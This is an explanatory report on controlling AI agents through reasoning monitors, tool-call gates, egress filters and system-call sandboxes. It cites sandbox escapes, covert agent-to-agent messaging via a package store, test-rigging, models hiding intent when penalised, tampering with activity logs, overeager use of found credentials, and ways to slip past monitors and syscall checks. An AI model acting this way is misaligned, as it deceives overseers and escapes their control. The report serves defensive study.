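# Controlling AI Agents at the Input-Output Boundary

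## What the input-output boundary is and what each layer can see

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. Its actions can delete files or send messages, so someone has to decide which ones to allow. One way is to read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, and intervene at signs of trouble. Another is to place controls at the input-output boundary, the set of points where data enters the agent's environment or an action leaves it. These controls allow or block an action regardless of the reasoning behind it.

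Most of the ideas behind boundary controls come from work on shared computers in the early 1970s, when the untrusted party was a person at a terminal.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program on the user's computer, called the harness, puts together a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, fetch a page, send a message or use another service. If the model returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds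 of tool calls.

The model only produces text. Another program must act on that text before any file on the user's machine changes, which makes a boundary control possible.

### One small task, four records

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a Python project. The agent runs the test and finds from the error message that a date-handling library is missing. It installs the library, runs the test again and reports success. The installation leaves traces in four places.

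In the chain of thought, the agent reasons that the test needs a library this machine lacks and that the setup notes list it, so it should install the library and try again. In Bolin's sample trace, the harness receives this reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so a customer can monitor only the summary.

The tool call is shorter and more exact. Codex's shell tool takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. When an agent installs a package, the record therefore contains the names of the installer and the package, and a folder, but not the agent's reason for installing it.

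The next layer down consists of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system's kernel. The shell starts the installer (`execve`), and the installer creates further processes (`clone`), opens files (`openat`) and requests a network connection (`connect`). A single command can produce many system calls. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced an agent that encountered hostile instructions while building a small C project. Its software recorded 521 events and merged them into 37.

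The last layer is the network traffic, which consists of a lookup of the package index's address, an encrypted connection and a download. An observer on the network can see the traffic's destination, time and volume, but usually not its content.

The four records can differ when an agent installs a package, because installation can do more than copy files. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) points out that it can immediately run the package's own code. The model has not read that code, and the coding agents tested in the paper rarely questioned where a package came from. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) makes the same point about scripts bundled with instructions for agents. These scripts run outside the model's context, so the model doesn't know in advance what they will do. If the installer for a date library copied the user's passwords, even a perfectly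 candid chain of thought would contain only the plan to install the library.

Records from the lower layers can expose malicious packages that have been labelled benign. In *QUT-DV25*, Mehedi, Jurdak and colleagues (2025) installed 14,271 Python packages, 7,127 of them malicious, on isolated machines. They recorded system calls, network traffic and file access during installation and for two minutes afterwards. Analysis of the traces revealed four malicious packages that had been labelled "benign", each with thousands of downloads.

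The lower records don't show why an agent acted. Zheng and colleagues observe that, in a log of system calls, an agent writing a data-analysis script looks just like a hijacked agent writing malware. Their system, AgentSight, therefore captures the agent's exchanges with the model as well as its system calls, and links the two by process ancestry, by matching details such as filenames, and by time, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that such links fail when an agent schedules a job that the operating system runs hours after the agent has exited. The job is then missing from the application's log, which contains only the scheduling, and the system-call log records the job without the request behind it. To preserve the connection, Bao and colleagues label the file that the agent wrote, and the label is still there when another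 program opens the file. They showed this working in two case studies but have not yet measured how often labels spread too far or get lost.

| Record | In the example | Control that reads it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Library missing; install it and rerun the test | Reasoning monitor | Whatever the package's own code does |
| Tool call | Installer, package name, folder | Tool-call gate | Effects of running the command |
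| System calls | Programs started, files opened, connections requested | System-call interposition | Purpose |
| Network traffic | Connection to the package index, size of the download | Egress filter | Changes to local files; usually the content sent |

### The controls

An egress filter controls which outside addresses a program may connect to and what it may send there. It commonly uses an allowlist, refusing anything not listed as permitted. In the example, the list would include the package index. If the installer tried to reach a machine not on the list, the connection would fail no matter who wrote the code. The filter does little to distinguish a good package from a bad one, since both come from the same address.

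System-call interposition means intercepting system calls so that a policy can allow, change or refuse them. It is one way to build a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside can reach. Interposition covers the agent's own commands, scripts inside packages and programs the agent has just written. A policy could let a package installer write to the project folder but keep it out of the folder that holds the user's keys. The policy has to name specific things such as these folders, because nobody has a way to write "share nothing sensitive" as a rule about system calls.

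A tool-call gate is a check outside the agent that allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. It works at roughly the level at which people describe actions (install this, delete that branch), so it can compare an action with what the user asked for. The check may be another language model or a fixed rule. For package installation, Bagmar and Saraf found that a fixed check of names, sources and versions before any code ran closed most of the gap they had measured.

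A reasoning monitor is a person or program that reads the model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. It is the only layer with access to the model's stated motives, and it can raise an alarm before the model acts. It works only if the model writes down its reasons in a form a reader can follow. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents offers some evidence on whether models do this.

Any of these controls can make two kinds of error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a gate for the company's coding agent, uses the standard measures of both. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Both rates matter, because a gate that blocks everything has a false-negative rate of zero but is useless. They are easy to misread because they have different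 denominators. If 100 of 100,000 tool calls are dangerous, a gate with a false-negative rate of 10 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent blocks 90 dangerous calls and misses 10. It also blocks 999 harmless calls, so about eleven in twelve blocks are false alarms. A user who gets used to overruling the gate will sooner or later let through a dangerous call that it had correctly blocked.

### The reference monitor

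In 1972 the US Air Force wanted to put people with different security clearances on the same computer. It was worried about a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. An agent with a shell is in much the same position as that user. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a defence called a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do.

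Anderson gave three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard as the check itself.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a user can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) Anderson equated this with being capable of proof.

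A commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Even if the operating system itself counted as the reference monitor, its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. It wasn't safe from tampering either, since testers had already broken in several times.

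Researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities apply the same scheme to agents in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). They treat the model as an untrusted component and put the monitor at what they call the action boundary, the interfaces through which an agent reaches files, commands, networks and stored state. The monitor can consist of several programs, such as egress filters and tool-call gates, as long as together they check every relevant action and can't be bypassed. An instruction in the prompt does not qualify as a monitor, however firmly worded. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the model receives the instruction in the same input as the untrusted data it is supposed to control, so the data can override it.

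Papers disagree about how much the monitor should take into account. *AgentKernel* (2026) argues that a check should consider what the agent intends and why, as well as which system call it issues. That is reasonable, because a system call reveals little. But a check that evaluates intentions is in practice another language model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that there is no formal specification against which to prove such a check correct. An attacker can also write text aimed at the checker. Evaluating intentions therefore makes Anderson's third requirement harder to meet, and a designer who wants both has to use more than one check.

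*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, two of which come up constantly in work on agents. Complete mediation generalizes Anderson's "always invoked": "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, explains the preference for allowlists. An omission from an allowlist makes a legitimate request fail and somebody complains, whereas an omission from a blocklist lets an action through and, in normal use, nobody notices.

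Agents often fall short on both counts. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task needs them. Access is hard to restrict in advance because the task is given in ordinary language and may change along the way. Mediation also has gaps. The sandbox that Bolin describes covers only Codex's own shell tool, and third-party tools have to provide their own safeguards. *YUL* (2026) notes that a coding agent often writes a package version directly into a project file, which bypasses a gate that inspects only install commands.

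### The confinement problem

Even if every access is properly checked, a program may still pass information out through whatever it uses to do its job. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The confinement problem is to constrain that program so that it cannot transmit the data to anyone except the customer. Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike bad work, which shows up as wrong output.

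Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. A bookkeeper, for example, might work in a client's office and secretly report to a competitor.

A storage channel is a place that the program can write to and an outsider can read from, either immediately or later. It is like a filing cabinet where a bookkeeper leaves a note and a competitor's friend can open the drawer.

A legitimate channel carries output that has to be sent anyway. For example, the bookkeeper must send an invoice, and the pence in the total can encode a figure from the client's accounts. Lampson's own example was the bill for running the program.

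A covert channel is something that was not intended for communication but is used to send information. For example, a bookkeeper could switch a desk lamp on and off while a confederate watches from across the street. In Lampson's version, one program varies the load on the computer and another measures the change in performance. The signal is noisy, but with suitable coding any nonzero effect can carry a message, though a fainter effect carries it more slowly.

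Forbidding the program to call any other program would solve the problem but make most programs useless. Lampson's milder rule was that anything the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. For instance, a customer can work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system can slow the program down to hide its real workload. Where masking takes too many resources, the customer can limit the channel's capacity and accept some leakage. In 1975 Steven Lipner concluded, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels carried an unreasonable penalty.

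For agents, the legitimate channel looks harder to control. Lampson estimated that a bill in a restricted format could carry only a few bits or tens of bits of stolen information. An agent's permitted output is prose and code, sometimes thousands of lines, and customers usually can't specify it in advance because they rely on the agent to work it out. That leaves plenty of room for steganography, which hides a message inside content that looks ordinary.

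### Four reasons for a dangerous action

In the 1970s, the assumed threat was a malicious user. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous, and most of them don't involve malice in the model.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. For example, if the installation fails for lack of permission, the agent might find an administrator's credential in a settings file and use it. The agent's reasoning would not be hostile. Its chain of thought may well mention the credential, but as a step in solving the problem, so a monitor looking for bad intentions would probably not flag it. A monitor that compared the plan with what the user had authorised would be more likely to catch it.

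An honest mistake leaves even less evidence in the agent's reasoning. If the agent wrongly believes that a shared resource is only for testing, or that a version is current, its reasoning repeats the error, and a reader would have to know the facts independently to notice it. Milder mistakes are common. In the *YUL* tests, agents declared an outdated dependency in 29 percent of runs with the model Opus and 39 percent with DeepSeek.

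Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction, although its user did not give it. The hostile party is the person who planted the text. The agent's chain of thought may show that it has taken up a new instruction, which would give a monitor evidence of the injection. But the agent may equally reason about the instruction as part of the job. Bagmar and Saraf saw an agent install a package with a deliberately misspelled name without raising any concern. When asked afterwards whether it had verified the package, the agent fully described the checks it had skipped.

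In the remaining case, the agent has misaligned goals and pursues an end of its own. Here its reasoning could contain a hostile plan, which a monitor might catch before the agent takes the first step. But the agent would also have a motive to keep the plan out of the text.

Anthropic's defence against all four is to block the action, which doesn't require diagnosing the cause. But this works only if the action breaks a rule. An agent might take steps that each look harmless while its reasoning reveals their purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that in this case the reasoning monitor is the control with a chance of catching it.

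## OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents' reasoning

OpenAI has long monitored the reasoning of the coding agents its staff use. In August 2026 it announced that it would extend this monitoring to every workload in which a model has tools. It set out the plan in a technical report on a July incident in which agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

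### What the monitors read and who responds

A monitor of this kind is normally another language model. OpenAI's monitors read whatever reasoning is available, the agent's tool calls and the order of those calls. They check for deception, sabotage, exfiltration, destructive behaviour, attempts to get around security controls, and reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended.

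Before the incident, the programme focused more on coding agents than on research workloads, such as training runs and tests of unreleased models. The agents that reached Hugging Face were running in one of those tests. By September, coverage was much wider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the new model, reported that the company monitored all internal tool use by Astra models and had paused any workload that did not yet comply. OpenAI had also put a similar monitor on customers' tool use, at what it called "significant compute cost".

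The system notifies security and research staff of concerning activity, and OpenAI aims for this to happen within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, it pages someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the work if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

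The 30 minutes for a notification start when the monitor surfaces the activity, which may be later than the activity itself. If the team then takes its full half-hour to investigate, the agent may keep running and make many more tool calls. The arrangement therefore works better against a plan that unfolds over hours or days than against a single irreversible command. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, which unfolded slowly. For faster actions, Codex has a separate tool-call gate called auto-review, in which a second model examines calls that need elevated permissions before they run.

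Outsiders have had little chance to check how well this monitoring works. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that AI companies now oversee their internal agents mainly with AI monitors, often built from the companies' own models. They want independent evaluators to work inside these companies and test specific claims, such as that the monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue agent, and can themselves be trusted. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

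### What reasoning shows that actions do not

A reasoning monitor can raise an alarm before the agent acts, whereas controls at the boundary can respond only once the agent attempts something. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that the main advantage of models that reason in human language is that an overseer can look for the intent to misbehave.

An agent's reasoning can also reveal the purpose of a step that looks harmless. In May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and that the two could communicate through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. It then saved a short note there asking for the file. OpenAI had given its agents credentials for the store and meant them to use it, so a filter on network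 addresses would have recorded an ordinary connection to a permitted service. The chain of thought showed that the agent was trying to contact other agents through a channel nobody had intended for that. The note was also a good clue, but a check would have needed some reason to look for messages in a package store.

Some plans are visible only across several steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The agent opens the test file, notes the expected results and adds a few lines to the program, after which the tests pass. Honest programmers do all of these things. But if the added lines return the expected results whenever they detect the test, the agent has cheated, and a reviewer who sees one tool call at a time could easily miss it. An agent that reasons its way to this shortcut will often write it down. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier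 reasoning models* (2025), researchers used a language model to read other models' reasoning and caught those models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on problems that were too hard.

The most systematic comparison of the two kinds of monitor is OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, and measures it with 13 evaluations of three types:

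- In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the agent's environment, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the agent's behaviour changed.
- A process evaluation uses a task with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems, and tests whether the monitor can tell which route the model took.
- For an outcome-property evaluation, researchers establish independently whether, say, the agent cheated, and test whether the monitor can predict it.

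The score combines both kinds of error. As the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, explains, it is the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate. In terms of the two error rates this is

(1 − false-negative rate) × (1 − false-positive rate).

A monitor that misses 10 percent of bad cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones scores 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25.

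In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Giving the monitor more time to think also helped more when it could read the reasoning. When the researchers asked a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", the reasoning behind its reply gave the monitor more information than the reply itself. There was at least one clear exception, a test of whether reasoning reveals sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), where monitorability was very low. All of these tests were staged, and they may not predict how well a monitor detects misbehaviour in real use.

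Stored reasoning is also useful after the fact. When OpenAI reviewed one training run that had contributed to the model behind the July incident, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that the agents should not have shared, had risen sharply. A count of network connections would probably have shown little change. The evidence was in the records while the problem grew, but OpenAI reviewed them only after the incident.

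### Reasoning that stays unwritten

For this monitoring to work, the model must write its reasoning down, the text must reflect what drives the action, and nothing must have shaped the text for its reader. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, add that the text must be in language a person can follow, the monitor must catch the harm described in it, and reading the text must improve on watching actions alone.

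Conventional language models write out their reasoning partly because they can do only a limited amount of computation for each word they produce. They handle a long problem by writing intermediate steps and reading them back. If a model can solve more of a problem without writing those steps, a monitor has less reasoning to check.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has been measuring how monitorable AI models are in tests before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site iFeng, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, while the best model AISI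 had tested before could manage only problems of about six minutes.

Models seem likely to get even better at reasoning without writing, because this ability comes from the same work that improves models in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the ability to lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after it has learned to predict text but before further training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so developers try to reduce it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence for the same correlation and called on all leading developers to publish it for their own models.

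Changes in a model's design can have the same effect. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that Astra is a "looped transformer", a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning internally. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed these reports.

Developers could choose to give up some performance for monitorability. OpenAI's 2025 study found that a smaller model given more time to reason could roughly match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI called the extra computation a "monitorability tax". It is unclear whether a company would accept this tax in a competitive market. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI disclosed Astra's reduced monitorability, drew a good deal of criticism for it, and released the model anyway.

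OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about long, complex sabotage, but less so about agents with broad permissions, since deleting a database or sending out a confidential file may take only one short command and little reasoning.

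### Reasoning that leaves out the motive

A chain of thought can be long and accurate and still omit the information a monitor needs. The model has to write down the steps of a difficult calculation, but it usually doesn't have to write down what the result is for. Stating the purpose is closer to a habit, which training can change.

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on mathematical reasoning rewritten in particular styles. Although the training did not involve concealment or monitors, the models became less likely to disclose things spontaneously in their reasoning. Side tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor. The results suggest that a developer could accidentally weaken its own monitors by adjusting something as seemingly harmless as tone.

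OpenAI has reported a decline of this kind in a released model. Its tests found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, as OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest. But if the flags depended partly on reading the reasoning, Astra would also receive fewer of them because it discloses less.

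### Reasoning shaped for its reader

In research from March 2025, OpenAI tried to train models not to have bad intentions by penalising them for "bad thoughts" that a monitor detected in their reasoning. Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the models learned to hide their intent. The penalty applied to what the monitor could see, so a model could avoid it by changing its reasoning text without changing its behaviour.

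For this reason OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space in which a model can think without punishment. But after the July incident the company said it would make wider use of reward models, which score an agent's behaviour during training, to discourage misalignment. If those models score the reasoning as well as the actions, they will bring back the pressure that made models hide their intent.

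Pressure can also arise unintentionally. Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain or look like. Low controllability is good for monitoring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that more training after the initial stage made them worse. By November, however, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, can increase controllability, and so can training on text that other models have written. In Astra-class models controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and models trained on the reasoning of a more controllable "teacher" became more controllable.

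AISI's results agree with the November finding. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not report how often models leave content out without being told to.

However, models sometimes respond to being watched. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in one evaluation, just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. In AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Google DeepMind has called the model harder to monitor than its predecessors, but describes its reasoning as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation.

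These findings show that reasoning monitors are a valuable control, but they may not remain effective. OpenAI concludes from its November study that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's announcement, that some of the relevant properties are weakening faster than they had expected. The critical essay *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year reasoning monitors will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives them, and says the company has no promising backup.

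Still, the failures researchers have measured occurred mostly when a model had been told to evade its monitor or withhold something. In real use, models' reasoning has often remained revealing. iFeng notes that some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity and weaken monitoring, but their reasoning about it was still transparent. A company that stopped reading chains of thought today would immediately lose this kind of evidence, and would gain protection against a problem that has so far appeared mainly in tests.

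### Monitors that see only actions

AISI also found that monitors that judge agents only by their actions, an obvious fallback if reasoning becomes less informative, are becoming less effective. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for models AISI had tested earlier. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 percent.

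The 45 percent figure comes from AISI's tests of a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it excludes the 64 percent of episodes in which the model refused to try. If refusals were equally common in every sandbox, undetected escapes made up about one in six of all episodes in the weakest sandbox. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. However, it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

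An action-only monitor must judge whether a series of actions looks suspicious, and a more capable agent can make that harder. Many boundary controls don't require this judgement. For example, an egress filter with an allowlist blocks connections to unlisted addresses whether the agent's written reasoning is candid, misleading or absent. But because the filter has no access to the agent's intentions, it would have allowed the agent in May to leave its note in the package store.

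## Sandlock and the interception of system calls

An egress filter covers only the network, while a sandbox that controls system calls can also stop a program from reading the wrong file or starting another program. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox of this kind for the commands that coding agents run on developers' Linux machines. The sandbox has about 7,000 lines of code and works without administrator rights.

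Wang and Zheng assume that anything the agent runs may be hostile, including install scripts, downloaded files and commands the model has written. Sandlock does not try to determine why a program does something. Wang and Zheng trust the operating system's kernel, the harness that runs the agent, and Sandlock's own supervisor, a process outside the sandbox that makes some of the decisions. They expect an agent to run dozens of short commands a minute on a machine that also holds the developer's private keys. The sandbox therefore has to start quickly and keep programs out of most of the home directory.

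Researchers have been building sandboxes like this for thirty years, and much of Sandlock's design responds to problems in the early ones.

### Janus and its pitfalls

In the 1990s the untrusted code was often a viewer, a program that a web browser opened to display a downloaded document. *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) describes Janus, a sandbox built to confine these viewers. One of them, ghostscript, had more than 60,000 lines of code, and older versions allowed a malicious document to read or write the user's files. Rewriting every viewer was unrealistic, but Goldberg and colleagues reasoned that a viewer could do little damage if they restricted its access to the operating system.

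Janus ran as a separate process and used an interface meant for debugging. When the viewer made a sensitive system call, the operating system paused it, and Janus checked the call against its policy and either let it proceed or made it fail. Anything the policy did not cover failed. Janus checked a file when the viewer opened it but did not check later reads and writes, since a program can only read or write a file it has already opened. The most common calls therefore ran at full speed, and tests with nine films and seven documents showed no significant slowdown. The whole system had about 2,100 lines of code.

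Garfinkel, in *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), reports what went wrong during later work on Janus. The problems fall into five groups:

- Janus kept its own record of facts that the operating system already knew, such as the type of each network connection, and the record could become outdated. Experienced programmers wrote that code, and nobody noticed the error for several years.
- Programs can often reach a resource indirectly. If one sandboxed program can read secrets and another can use the network, the two may be able to leak together what neither could leak alone.
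- Something can change between the moment a sandbox checks a request and the moment the kernel carries it out.
- It is hard to forbid part of a complicated interface. Garfinkel goes through three successive rules for symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files, and each rule leaves a gap.
- Refusing a call can itself cause harm. Some programs start with high privileges and then ask the kernel to remove them. If a sandbox refuses that request and the program doesn't check the result, it carries on with the privileges.

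Indirect paths are still a problem, partly because operating systems keep gaining features. Linux's io_uring interface, for example, lets a program queue work for the kernel without making a separate system call for each operation. In February 2026, according to *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the Linux sandbox of OpenAI's Codex began blocking the calls that set up and run io_uring when the agent has no network access.

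### The gap between check and use

The most serious problem with this early approach was that what a request referred to could change between the check and the action. When a program asks to open a file, it gives the kernel the location in its own memory where it keeps the file's name. A checker outside the kernel reads the name from that location and approves it. The kernel then reads the same location and opens the file. If another part of the program has changed the name in the meantime, the kernel opens a different file from the one the checker approved. A similar problem occurs when the name stays the same but comes to refer to a different file.

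Watson, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), examined three interception systems and found exploitable gaps in all of them. In one system, 16 of the 23 policy modules had at least one gap. Some gaps let a program do something the policy forbade, and others made the audit log record actions that never happened.

These systems resemble Anderson's reference monitor in that every request passes through them, but Watson calls the resemblance misleading because the request they check may differ from the one the kernel carries out. Attempted fixes, such as locking the program's memory during a call, had their own flaws and could break legitimate programs. Watson argued for checks inside the kernel, at the point where it uses the file or connection. According to MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025), Linux, Windows and macOS have all since added sandboxing to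 their kernels, partly for this reason.

Agents make these gaps more worrying. In a post about sandboxes for coding agents, Jarkko Sakkinen worried less about how clever an agent is than about how quickly it reacts to its environment, and concluded, "Races cannot exist."

### What Sandlock fixes before a program starts

Sandlock makes each decision at the earliest point where it can do so reliably. If the decision can be made before the program starts, Sandlock gives the kernel a fixed rule. If it depends on what the program does, the supervisor decides. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide without a gap between check and use, Sandlock refuses the action.

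The fixed rules for files use Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process restrict itself. A rule names a folder and the actions a process may perform on anything inside it (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). The process can add restrictions later but never remove them, and every program it starts inherits them. The kernel enforces the rule when it opens the file, so nobody can swap the name after the check.

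Landlock can also restrict network ports. When Wang and Zheng wrote their paper, these rules covered only TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. Salaün's October 2026 documentation also lists UDP, which programs use for tasks such as looking up addresses. But a Landlock rule specifies a port, not a destination, so a rule that allows web connections cannot limit them to one site.

Sandlock's other fixed layer is a seccomp filter, a small program that the kernel runs whenever the sandboxed program makes a system call. The filter can refuse the call, let it through or refer it to the supervisor. It can check the type of call and the raw arguments, but it cannot read text stored at a memory address. This protects it from the gap that Watson exploited, but it also means that the filter cannot tell which file a program is trying to open. The kernel's documentation, *seccomp filter*, warns that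 "system call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for sandbox developers. Sandlock uses Landlock to control file access and the filter mainly for calls that Landlock does not cover.

Sandlock creates a new process, which first gives up the ability to gain privileges, then applies the Landlock rules to itself and finally installs the filter. The agent's command starts only once the supervisor is ready, so no untrusted code runs unsupervised. Sandlock refuses to run on a kernel too old to support all the rules, although the documentation for Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026) shows that developers can now choose to accept weaker protection.

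### What the supervisor decides during the run

Some decisions depend on details known only while a program is running, such as the server it wants to contact. For these, the filter pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes this notification feature as "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy". If the supervisor approves the call, the kernel reads the program's memory again, and the contents may have changed since the supervisor checked them.

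For network connections, Sandlock closes the gap by never letting the original call continue. The supervisor copies the destination address once and checks the copy against the allowlist. It then makes the connection itself, using a duplicate of the program's end of the connection. The program can still change its own memory, but this no longer affects where the connection goes.

Launching a program (`execve`) needs a different solution because the new program replaces the process that made the call, so the supervisor cannot make the call on that process's behalf. Instead, the supervisor freezes every process and thread that could alter the launch arguments, then reads the arguments before letting the kernel continue. It also registers each new process before that process runs any code, so that it can find every process it needs to freeze. If either step fails, the launch fails.

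A developer can write a function that receives these launches and connections and decides whether to allow, refuse or flag them. Wang and Zheng suggest using it to notice when a job enters a new phase. Installing packages requires network access, for example, but running tests often doesn't, so the function can cut off the network when the test program starts. According to Multikernel, this cut is permanent, and the function cannot grant more network access than the limits set at the start. Wang and Zheng do not rely on the function to contain hostile code, which could rename a forbidden tool.

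The supervisor also limits memory and the number of processes. Wang and Zheng consider these limits good enough for buggy programs, but recommend the kernel's own resource controls when an adversary may try to exhaust the machine.

### Reversing file changes

Sandlock can hold back a program's changes to files until the program finishes. The supervisor redirects everything the program writes into a separate layer and checks that layer first when the program reads a file. The program sees its own changes, while the real project stays as it was. At the end, Sandlock can merge the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry run lists every file the command would have added, modified or deleted, then discards the changes.

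By default, Sandlock merges the changes if the command succeeds and discards them if it fails. Success means only that the program exited without reporting an error, which a malicious program can easily do. A developer who wants protection against hostile changes has to review them before merging.

Sandlock cannot reverse anything sent over the network. Wang and Zheng propose holding outgoing web requests until the harness accepts the rest of the work, but they have not built this. Holding requests would also be awkward for any program that needs a reply before it can continue.

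### Splitting a task into stages

Even a well-confined program can leak data if it legitimately has access to private data, untrusted content and the network. Wang and Zheng call this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term they borrow from Simon Willison. Prompt injection is especially dangerous here because one planted instruction can make the agent read the private data and send it over the network.

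Sandlock lets a developer split a task into a pipeline, in which each stage has its own restrictions and passes its output to the next. Suppose an agent has to compare a supplier's web page with a company's confidential prices. The first stage downloads the page and can use the network, but cannot read the price list. The second stage reads both the page and the prices, but has no network access. If the page contains an instruction to send the prices to a stranger, the second stage cannot carry it out.

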